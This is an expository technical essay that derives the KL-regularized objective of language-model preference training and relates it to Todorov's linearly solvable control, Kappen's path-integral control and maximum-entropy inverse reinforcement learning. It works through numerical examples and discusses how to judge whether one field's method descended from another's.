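# From KL-Regularized Control and Control as Inference to Language Model Alignment

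## The shared objective and what would count as evidence of descent

Preference optimization is the stage of training that adjusts a language model so that people rate its answers more highly. The usual methods balance earning a high reward, a numerical score for the quality of an answer, against staying statistically close to a fixed reference model, usually the same model before reward training began. Several older fields worked with this balance. Control theorists penalized pushing a random system away from its passive dynamics, meaning how it moves when the controller does nothing. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning added a bonus for random behaviour to the ordinary reward, and control as inference recast choosing actions as calculating probabilities. Reward-weighted regression, a method from robot learning, fitted a controller to its own past attempts and gave the better ones more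 weight.

Language-model developers may have taken the KL-regularized objective from control research, or they may have arrived at it independently, since the mathematics is short and has many uses. The question matters beyond credit because, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) warns, "vestigial assumptions" from earlier technologies can become blind spots in the training of language models. The optimization methods have stayed much the same, although a control problem such as minimizing a machine's energy use has a clear standard of success and a conversation usually does not.

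### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The text a user supplies is the prompt, x, and the text the model adds is the response, y. The probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs through trial and reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated a language model as a policy in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, with a reward function $r(x,y)$ that gives each pair of prompt and response a number.

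Staying close to the reference model needs a measure of closeness, and the standard one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q changes the value. Reverse KL averages the log-ratio over samples from the trained model, so it becomes large when that model often produces responses that are rare under the other distribution. Forward KL averages over samples from the other distribution, and it becomes large when the trained model gives little probability to something common there. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that supervised fine-tuning (training on a fixed set of example responses) minimizes a forward KL to the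 data. The penalty in reward training is a reverse KL, which is easy to estimate by sampling a response from the trained model, computing its log-probability under both models, and subtracting.

The KL-regularized objective for a given prompt is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right),$$

where the first term is the average reward of the model's responses and the temperature β is the price of moving away from the reference. Training maximizes the average of this quantity over many prompts. Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty inside the reward, by subtracting β times the log-ratio from the score of each sampled response. They gave several reasons for having it. It acts as a bonus for randomness. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the learned reward is valid. In their style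 tasks it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since the human judges rated style alone. The second reason seems to belong to learned rewards in particular: a controller with a known cost function has no such range to stay inside.

### The exact optimum

The objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes a rearrangement much like completing the square. Drop the prompt from the notation and write both terms as one sum:

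$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The last fraction almost makes the sum a KL divergence. Its denominator, however, does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by the partition function Z repairs that:

$$Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

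Substituting $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ for the denominator gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the trained model equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$, the tilted distribution, is the unique optimum, and the maximum value is β log Z. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training search agents, contains this proof almost line for line, with a coefficient γ in place of 1/β. The last equation also shows that any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its reverse KL to the tilted distribution.

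Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, so the best response is the rarest. The weight of each response is its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
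| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.294 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.285 | 1.85 | 0.081 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 0.421 | 20.17 | 0.888 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.384 | 1 | Z = 22.72 | 1 |

At β = 1, the tilt multiplies C's weight by about 20, which makes C the most likely response, though A and B together still have more than half of the probability. Halving β doubles the exponent, which raises the multiplier to about 403 and gives C almost all of the probability. A very large β would leave the reference model nearly unchanged.

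The KL penalty can make the policy with the highest reward a poor choice. A policy that always produces C earns the full reward of 3, but its KL from the reference is log 20, about 2.996, so at β = 1 its objective is only 0.004. The reference model scores 0.40, its average reward, because it incurs no penalty. The tilted distribution is optimal and scores log Z, or 0.869. At β = 0.5, always producing C scores 1.50, close to the optimum of 1.56. Between the β = 1 optimum and the reference model, the reverse KL is 0.680 and the forward KL is 0.469.

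Two properties of the formula recur in the theory of preference training. First, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the distribution unchanged, because it multiplies Z and the weights by the same factor. Second, a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

In practice nobody can compute Z by summing its terms. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, in their style tasks, continuations of 24 tokens, which allows roughly 10^113 responses to each prompt. In one experiment, where a sentiment classifier supplied a known reward, they estimated the optimum by sampling and compared training runs with it. A network also has to approach the tilted distribution through many small parameter updates, and the formula does not guarantee that it will get there.

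### From human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this objective when nobody can write the reward down. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses, and the result normally becomes the reference model. They then sample pairs of responses, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model, a second network that assigns each response a score, to those choices. Finally, they train the language model to maximize the KL-regularized objective under the learned reward, in most early work with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Ziegler and colleagues had done this with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their judges picked the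 best of four continuations, 5,000 times for each style task and 60,000 times for summarization, and the final phase used two million sampled responses. They either fixed β or adjusted it during training, raising it when the measured KL exceeded a target and lowering it when the KL fell short.

Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores produce choices, usually the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers one response to another to the logistic function of the difference between their rewards, $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. With the rewards of the example, people would prefer B to A 73 percent of the time, C to B 88 percent and C to A 95 percent. The reward model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the choice people made. Only differences between rewards matter, and the odds multiply along a chain,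 so the odds of C over A equal those of C over B times those of B over A. Real preferences break the assumption. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point to groups of annotators who want different things and to cycles, in which people prefer one response to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. No single list of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Disagreement is also common. On four-way comparisons of sentiment and summaries, Ziegler and colleagues agreed even with one another only about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent.

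### What would show descent

Reweighting a distribution by an exponential is older than reinforcement learning and modern control theory, so a matching formula does not by itself show influence. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, credit the underlying identity, the Gibbs variational principle, to a 1902 work by the physicist J. Willard Gibbs. Under this identity, log Z is the highest value that an expected score minus a KL divergence can reach, which is the result derived above with β set to one. The identity appears wherever someone balances an average against a KL divergence. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) uses it to connect the planning equations for agents that guard against the worst case, agents that are sensitive to risk and agents with an entropy bonus.

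The history of the Bradley-Terry model is a reason to be careful about inferring descent from a shared objective. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations, from axioms about choice to the "winner stays on" rule of pub pool. It also notes that a 1988 derivation by maximum entropy seems to have been written without knowledge of a similar one from 1986. If researchers within one branch of statistics could miss work from two years earlier, researchers in control theory and language modelling could easily have missed each other's.

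Carvalho (2023), writing on the history of ideas in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, complains that scholars too often infer influence from resemblance. Carvalho's example is the quarrel over the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. Georg Jellinek compared passages and traced the Declaration to American bills of rights, but Émile Boutmy also compared texts and traced it to Rousseau. Later research found that the document had several sources and was full of compromises. Carvalho proposes looking for the causal link itself, which for training methods means asking what the developers had read and what they took from it.

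A derivation can show that two methods optimize the same quantity, and under what conditions, but not whether one descended from the other. That result is worth knowing even if no one in one field had ever heard of the other. A derivation can also expose a false match, for instance when two papers both use a KL divergence but take it in opposite directions.

Documents are the evidence for transmission, though citations need careful reading. In a survey of authors, *Status drives how we cite* (2020) found that 53.6 percent of references had at most a minor influence on the citing authors' research choices. The estimated chance of a major influence was 6.2 percent for a reference with a single citation and 20.6 percent for one with 10,000. A review of such studies, *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), reports that the number of times a paper mentions a source is one of the better signs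 of the source's influence. Where the mention appears should matter too. A citation attached to a step of the method, with a statement that the step follows earlier work, is much stronger evidence than one in a list of related research.

Citations can also give an incomplete picture of how ideas are related. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, they cited four earlier works for the tilted optimum. Three years later, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi credited the same result to the DPO paper and one other work, so someone who read only the survey would miss some of the result's earlier history. Lambert and colleagues found little mention in the RLHF literature of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, although it is closely related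 to fitting a reward model. They attributed this to the engineering path by which RLHF developed.

Theorems and experiments can help distinguish inherited assumptions that are needed from those kept out of habit, but they are not evidence of who read whom. A theorem can show what fails without an assumption, such as a correct reward or a reference model that gives some probability to every good response. An experiment can change β or replace the reference model, hold the rest of the training fixed, and measure how much worse the results are.

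Developers' published training recipes may differ from the textbook objective. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, have no penalty for departing from a reference model. Without this penalty, β is zero and the tilted distribution is no longer the optimum. In the three-response example, the optimal policy would then always produce C, whatever probability the reference model had given it.

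## Derivations from linearly solvable control

The tilted distribution appeared in control theory as the solution to a planning problem. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov looked for a class of problems in which a computer could find the best behaviour without searching through every possible action. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives a fuller account with more applications.

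### Choosing the next state directly

A Markov decision process is the standard model of planning under uncertainty. In state x the controller picks an action a and pays a cost $\ell(x,a)$, and the system moves to a next state x′ with probability $p(x' \mid x,a)$. Control theorists minimize costs where language-model developers maximize rewards, so the signs are reversed throughout. The central quantity is the optimal cost-to-go, v(x), the expected total cost from state x onward if the controller makes the best possible choices. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

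$$v(x) = \min_a \left\{ \ell(x,a) + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot\mid x,a)}\left[v(x')\right] \right\}.$$

The minimum makes this equation hard to solve. The unknown v appears on both sides, and a planner generally has to try every action in every state, then repeat this as its estimates of v improve.

Todorov dispensed with separate actions. The controller specifies a probability distribution $u(x' \mid x)$ over next states, and the system follows it. If that were free, the controller would simply send the system to its goal, so each step has a price:

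$$\ell(x,u) = q(x) + \mathrm{KL}\left(u(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

Here q(x) is the cost of being in state x, and $p(x' \mid x)$ now stands for the passive dynamics. The KL term is a reverse KL, like the penalty in RLHF. The controller may not use any transition that has zero probability under the passive dynamics, which in a physical system excludes impossible moves such as a jump straight to the goal.

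Todorov's 2006 paper describes the KL term as the controller's expected payment. Before each transition, the controller sets a price of log(u/p) for every possible next state. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects that amount if the price is negative.

The 2009 paper illustrates the trade-off with a coin that is fair without control. Heads costs 1 and tails costs 0. The best controller biases the coin until heads has probability 0.27, for a total expected cost of 0.38. Leaving the coin fair would cost 0.50. Forcing tails every time would cost log 2, or 0.69, all of it from the KL term.

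### Why the Bellman equation becomes linear

Putting the new cost into the Bellman equation gives

$$v(x) = q(x) + \min_u \sum_{x'} u(x'\mid x)\left[\log\frac{u(x'\mid x)}{p(x'\mid x)} + v(x')\right].$$

Todorov then defined the desirability function, $z(x) = e^{-v(x)}$, which is large where the cost-to-go is small. Since $v(x') = -\log z(x')$, the two terms in the bracket merge into one log-ratio:

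$$v(x) = q(x) + \min_u \sum_{x'} u(x'\mid x)\,\log\frac{u(x'\mid x)}{p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')}.$$

As in the derivation of the tilted distribution, the denominators need normalizing before the sum is a KL divergence. Let $G(x) = \sum_{x'} p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')$, the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Multiplying and dividing each denominator by G(x) gives

$$v(x) = q(x) - \log G(x) + \min_u \mathrm{KL}\left(u(\cdot\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{p(\cdot\mid x)\,z(\cdot)}{G(x)}\right).$$

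Only the last term depends on u, and its minimum is zero, which the controller reaches with the optimal transition rule

$$u^*(x'\mid x) = \frac{p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')}{G(x)}.$$

The controller therefore takes the passive dynamics and reweights each next state by its desirability. With the minimum gone, $v(x) = q(x) - \log G(x)$, and exponentiating both sides (after a change of sign) leaves

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)} \sum_{x'} p(x'\mid x)\,z(x').$$

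This equation is linear in z because the unknown desirabilities are only multiplied by known numbers and added together. A problem with n states becomes n linear equations, with $z = e^{-q}$ at the goal states, which a standard solver can solve in one pass. The 2006 paper derives the same equation with Lagrange multipliers, a calculus technique for optimizing under a constraint, here that each row of probabilities sums to one. The equation stays linear under most ways of adding up costs over time. Todorov found one exception, discounting, which gives later costs less weight and puts a power of z on the right-hand side.

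Substituting the linear equation into itself, step after step until the system reaches a goal, gives a formula without any recursion:

$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{passive}}\left[\exp\left(-\sum_t q(x_t)\right)\right].$$

The average is over trajectories of the uncontrolled system, so observing that system is enough to work out the optimal control. Todorov used this to build a learning method called Z-learning, which moves its estimate of z(x) a little towards $e^{-q(x)}$ times the estimate at the observed next state. On a larger grid-world maze in the 2006 paper, Z-learning converged faster than Q-learning, a standard method that has to learn a separate value for every action in every state.

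On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's approximation ran about five times as fast as dynamic programming written for the task, and after rounding it recovered every shortest-path length. In a simulation of parking a car on a hill, it found equally good controllers about ten times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration. Linearity also means that if the exponentiated final cost of a new task is a weighted sum of those of old tasks, the new task's desirability function is the same weighted sum of the old tasks' desirability functions. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses this property to act on new tasks without further training.

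Todorov ran the derivation backwards as well. Taking logarithms of the optimal transition rule gives

$$\log\frac{u^*(x'\mid x)}{p(x'\mid x)} = v(x) - q(x) - v(x'),$$

so the log-ratio between controlled and passive behaviour contains information about the costs. Todorov used it to infer a controller's costs from its observed movements, by a convex optimization that never has to guess a cost function and solve the control problem again. DPO also reads a reward from a log-ratio of two policies, though from comparisons of responses.

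### Continuous time, noise and effort

For systems that move continuously, Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, had found a similar simplification a year before Todorov's first paper. In one dimension the system follows

$$dx = \left(b(x,t) + u\right)dt + d\xi,$$

where b is its natural drift, u is the controller's push and ξ is random noise with variance ν per unit of time. The controller pays a final cost φ(x), a running cost V(x,t) that depends on where the system is, and $\tfrac{1}{2}Ru^2$ for pushing. Writing J for the optimal cost-to-go, and primes for derivatives in x, the best push is $u = -J'/R$. The continuous-time Bellman equation then reads

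$$-\partial_t J = V + bJ' - \frac{(J')^2}{2R} + \frac{\nu}{2}J''.$$

The squared term makes it nonlinear. Kappen removed that term with a logarithmic transformation, $J = -\lambda\log\psi$, which goes back to Schrödinger and which Wendell Fleming had brought into control theory in 1978. Under the transformation the squared term becomes $-\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2R}(\psi'/\psi)^2$. The second derivative of a logarithm produces another squared term, with the opposite sign: $+\tfrac{\nu\lambda}{2}(\psi'/\psi)^2$. They cancel exactly when

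$$\lambda = \nu R,$$

and what remains is linear in ψ, the continuous counterpart of desirability.

In one dimension, some λ always satisfies this condition. In several dimensions, ν and R become matrices, and a single number λ must satisfy $\nu = \lambda B R^{-1} B^{\mathsf{T}}$, where B describes how the controls enter the system. A longer companion paper, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, explains that under this restriction, R must penalize control heavily in directions with little noise, and the controller cannot act in directions with none. Roughly, noise and control must act in the same dimensions.

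Kappen's solution, like Todorov's, is an average over uncontrolled paths:

$$\psi(x,t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{passive}}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\phi(x(t_f)) + \int_t^{t_f} V(x(\tau),\tau)\,d\tau\right)\right)\right],$$

where $t_f$ is the final time. A computer can estimate it by simulating many random paths, deleting paths at a rate V/λ as they pass through costly regions, and averaging $e^{-\phi/\lambda}$, with deleted paths counting as zero. The best push at the start is the average of the paths' initial random kicks, weighted by how well each path turned out.

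The estimate can be very poor when good paths are rare. Kappen tested it on a particle that had to drift through one of two gaps in a wall. Most simulated paths hit the wall, and even with 100,000 paths from each starting point, the estimated cost-to-go was off by up to about 6. Kappen then aimed the samples along the best noise-free routes through the gaps and reweighted them to correct for the change. With 100 paths, the largest error fell to about 0.1.

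The KL penalty in these problems measured physical effort. In Todorov's continuous version, the passive and controlled movements over a short time h are both normally distributed, with the same spread and different means. The KL divergence between them is $h\lVert u\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where u is the control and σ is the noise amplitude. This is the usual quadratic formula for control energy. For a point mass, u is a force. *Hierarchy through Composition* gives the example of a pole balanced on a cart, whose passive dynamics are the physics with the motor off, so any departure from them takes energy.

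The controlled system also determines the penalty's weight, λ. Since λ = νR, where ν is the noise level and R is the control cost, changing λ requires changing the noise or the control cost. Kappen treats λ as a temperature and illustrates the effect of noise with a drunken spider on its way home. A sober spider can cross the lake by a narrow bridge, but a drunken one sways at random and could fall in, so it does better to walk around.

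In some of Todorov's own applications, the KL penalty had no physical meaning. In the router calculation, the passive dynamics are a random walk on the network, and departing from it takes no energy. The objective adds an amount ρ, which Todorov was free to choose, for every step spent away from the destination. As ρ grows, the KL term becomes negligible next to the length of the path. Dividing the objective by ρ shows that raising ρ is equivalent to lowering the KL weight, 1/ρ, towards zero. Todorov used a ρ of 40 for the main comparison, because a much larger value makes $e^{-\rho}$ round to zero on a computer. A developer who chooses the KL weight β to get good training results is doing something closer to this than to modelling a motor.

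### The three responses as a token tree

Text generation fits Todorov's framework if a state is a prefix (the prompt and the tokens so far) and the reference model supplies the passive dynamics. The state cost is zero for an unfinished prefix and −reward/β for a finished response, so a finished response has desirability exp(reward/β). The path formula then gives the desirability of any prefix as the average of exp(reward/β) over completions sampled from the reference model. For the prompt alone, this average is the partition function Z.

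The three-response example becomes a small tree if the model writes each response in two tokens. The first token is a, with reference probability 0.95, or b, with 0.05. Token a leads to response A or response B, and token b always leads to C. Their overall reference probabilities are still 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so after a the reference model picks A with probability 0.70/0.95, or 0.737, and B with probability 0.263. At β = 1, the calculation starts from the finished responses and works backwards:

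$$z(a) = 0.737 \times e^0 + 0.263 \times e^1 = 1.452, \qquad z(b) = e^3 = 20.09,$$

$$z(\text{prompt}) = 0.95 \times 1.452 + 0.05 \times 20.09 = 2.384.$$

The optimal transition rule then gives a new probability for every step.

| Step | Reference probability | Desirability after the step | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to a | 0.95 | 1.452 | 0.579 |
| Prompt to b | 0.05 | 20.09 | 0.421 |
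| a to A | 0.737 | 1 | 0.507 |
| a to B | 0.263 | 2.718 | 0.493 |
| b to C | 1 | 20.09 | 1 |

The probability of token b rises from 0.05 to 0.421, which is the probability of C under the whole-sequence formula. Multiplying along the other branches gives 0.294 for A and 0.285 for B, which also match that formula. The penalties also match. The first token contributes 0.611 to the reverse KL and the second 0.069 on average, for a total of 0.680.

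Using average rewards in place of desirabilities gives b too high a probability. The reference model's average reward after a is 0.263, so weighting a by exp(0.263) and b by exp(3) would give b a probability of 0.448. The average undervalues a because it is taken over the reference model's completions, whereas the optimal policy would go on to favour B. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for steering a language model with learned values, criticizes two earlier methods, CD and VAS, for this substitution and shows simple cases in which it fails to maximize the reward or strays too far from the reference.

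### Which assumptions carry over to text

The derivation assumes that the controller can choose any distribution over next states, that it knows the passive dynamics and the costs, and that the problem fixes the weight on the KL term.

Linearly solvable control assumes that a controller can freely choose the next state. This is a strong assumption, because ordinary controllers choose an action and the system's dynamics determine the next state. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022), a survey of control methods, lists it among the framework's formal assumptions. Todorov acknowledged that a controller in the continuous version can shift the distribution of the next state but cannot change its shape. He also considered it a significant limitation that controls and noise must be able to cause the same transitions, because a gust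 of wind may push an aircraft in a direction that its controls cannot.

Text generation satisfies the assumption exactly. In Zhou and colleagues' formalization, each transition appends the chosen token to the prefix, so each token leads to a single, distinct new prefix. The model's distribution over tokens is therefore also a distribution over next states. The only randomness comes from sampling the token, so there is no outside disturbance that the controls cannot affect. A network with limited capacity may fail to represent the best distribution, but the problem itself excludes only what the reference model excludes. Agents that call external tools are different because the model does not choose the text the tools return.

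The passive dynamics are better known for language models than in most control problems. Developers have the reference model and can compute the probability of any next token, whereas an engineer has to measure or approximate the physics. The other assumptions hold less well for language models. Z-learning can work without a formula for the cost, but it uses the true cost of each state it visits, while RLHF has only a learned reward. In the control problem, the noise and the penalty on effort determine λ, but nothing in a conversation determines β in this way.

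### When the next state is partly out of the controller's hands

Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, examined what happens to the linear equation when an action does not determine the next state. Their controller chooses a policy over actions, with a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. It also plans with an imagined set of transition probabilities, with a second KL penalty for departing from the real ones. The two penalties can have different weights.

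If the imagined transitions have to equal the real ones, the equation is generally nonlinear, because an ordinary average over next states sits inside an exponential. Linearity returns when the controller may imagine favourable transitions and the two penalties have equal weight. The equation is then

$$z_t = \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\left[e^{-\lambda c_t}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{transitions}}\left[z_{t+1}\right]\right],$$

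where both averages use the reference behaviour, $c_t$ is the cost of the step and λ is the inverse of the shared penalty weight, like 1/β and unlike Kappen's λ. The path formula and the ability to add solutions return with it.

The linear equation overvalues actions whose rewards depend on chance outcomes that the controller cannot influence. Suppose that, with β = 1, an action earns a reward of 3 or 0 depending on a fair coin toss. Its average reward is 1.5. The linear equation averages the desirabilities instead, (20.09 + 1)/2 = 10.54, which corresponds to a value of 2.36. That value would be right if the controller could bias the coin and incur a KL penalty for doing so. Bhole and colleagues accordingly classify the problem as risk-seeking.

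The difficulty disappears when the dynamics are deterministic. Each action has one possible result, and any imagined alternative would incur an infinite KL penalty, so the imagined transitions must match the real ones. A penalty on the policy alone is then enough to give a linear equation. Ordinary text generation has deterministic dynamics, which is why the token tree reproduced the whole-sequence answer without any assumption about risk.

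### Why long text defeats the exact calculation

A linear equation is easy to solve only if it has a manageable number of unknowns, and in language generation every prefix is an unknown. The router map had fewer than 200,000 unknowns, far below the roughly 10^113 possible responses in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks. Many routes through a network pass through the same router, so one calculation serves them all, but two different prefixes never lead to the same state because the state includes everything written so far.

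Sampling avoids the enumeration but has the same weakness that Kappen found with the wall. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, response C supplies 89 percent of Z, although the reference model produces it only 5 percent of the time. A batch of 20 reference responses has a 36 percent chance of containing no C. The estimate of Z then averages about 2.7, while the true value is 22.7. Lowering β or lengthening the text usually makes the estimate worse, because a few rare responses then dominate the average.

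Sampling can still be good enough for estimating a single value at the prompt. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) trains on problems with right-or-wrong answers and estimates the prompt's value from several reference responses. If the reference model succeeds with probability $s$, the desirability is $1 - s + s\,e^{1/\beta}$, so only $s$ has to be estimated. The paper argues that the estimate's bias and variance remain manageable under realistic conditions. Steering the generation itself requires far more sampling, because each candidate token at each step needs its own value, estimated from a separate batch of completions.

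Researchers therefore train a network to predict the values. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes training on completed samples from the reference model as the common approach. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) learns functions called twists to guide sampling. The optimal twist for a prefix is its expected future potential, which is called desirability in linearly solvable control.

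Zhou and colleagues generate part of a response with their current steered model, let the reference model finish it, and record the reward. They use many such samples to train a network to predict the distribution of rewards that the reference model would earn from each prefix. That distribution does not depend on β, so the same network works for any β, and the prediction target stays fixed as the steered model improves. Z-learning shares this advantage because it learns the optimal values from passive behaviour. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a value network with one billion parameters steered a language model with 70 billion.

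Another experiment used a path-finding puzzle in which d paths leave a central node, and ordinary next-token training teaches a model to guess the first step. Policy-based methods such as REINFORCE, which update the language model's own weights, never exceeded an accuracy of 1/d, while the steered model was close to perfect. CD did about as well as the steered model, even though it uses the plain average reward. The result therefore supports steering by learned values but gives little reason to think that the exact desirability mattered on this task.

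The usual training methods adjust the language model until its token probabilities approach the optimal ones, without computing desirabilities. The optimal probabilities already include the lookahead. When unfinished prefixes have zero cost, the optimal transition rule makes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one equal to the desirability after the token divided by the desirability before it. For token b, the probability ratio is 0.421/0.05 and the desirability ratio is 20.09/2.384, both about 8.4. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that models that predict one token at a time correspond to models that score whole sequences. The link between them is a special case of the soft Bellman equation, the form that the desirability recursion takes in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

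## Derivations from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and control as inference

Todorov wanted to make optimal control easier to compute. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers, who usually choose sensible routes but not always the best ones. Their model also gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, and they learned the reward from human behaviour, as RLHF does.

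### Learning a reward from taxi routes

In their version of inverse reinforcement learning, Ziebart and colleagues described each route ζ by a list of features, f(ζ), such as its miles of interstate and number of left turns. They assumed that a route's reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·f(ζ), so the task was to find the weights θ.

An earlier method, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, required the model's routes to have the same average features as the drivers' routes. Expected reward is the weighted sum of these averages, so the model's routes then earn the same expected reward as the drivers' routes, whatever the true weights are. But many distributions over routes can match the averages, and the method gave no rule for choosing among them.

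Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy, $H(P) = -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice would favour some routes for reasons that the data do not supply. To find it, attach a multiplier to each feature constraint (together these form θ) and a multiplier μ to the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

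$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\zeta) + \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

The exponential form therefore follows from matching averages while assuming as little else as possible, and the multipliers are the reward weights. Minimizing the KL divergence to a reference distribution under the same constraints would give a tilted distribution, in which this exponential is multiplied by the reference probability.

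Maximum likelihood fits the weights to the demonstrations. The gradient is the drivers' average features minus the model's, so if the drivers cover more interstate miles than the model's routes do, the weight on interstate miles rises.

The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 withheld trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The best competing model that assigned probabilities to routes reached 77.3 percent. On a geometric average, the maximum-entropy model gave the withheld routes nearly three times as much probability as that competitor did.

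Given that a driver took one of two particular routes, the model gives the first a probability of $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, although nobody in the taxi study compared routes. The taxi model uses one exponential distribution to describe both the drivers who produced the data and the behaviour it predicts, whereas RLHF uses two. The Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators' choices, and the tilted distribution, with its own temperature β, describes the trained language model.

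### The soft Bellman equations

The competing model in the taxi study chose each turn with a probability proportional to the exponential of the best reward obtainable afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues used a small map to show that this model can give routes with equal reward different probabilities. Three routes of equal reward lead from A to B. Route 3 separates from the others at the first junction, while routes 1 and 2 share a road and split later. Both options at the first junction offer the same best reward, so the competing model gives route 3 a probability of one half and routes 1 and 2 one quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route one third.

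A turn-by-turn rule can reproduce the equal split if the value of a junction reflects how many good continuations it has. The soft Bellman equations do this:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right],$$

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of the state. An ordinary Bellman equation sets V(s) to the largest Q. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a soft maximum, which approaches the largest Q as β shrinks. On the small map, with β = 1 and all rewards zero, the second junction has value log 2. At the first junction, the shared road therefore has weight 2 and route 3 has weight 1, so each route has probability one third.

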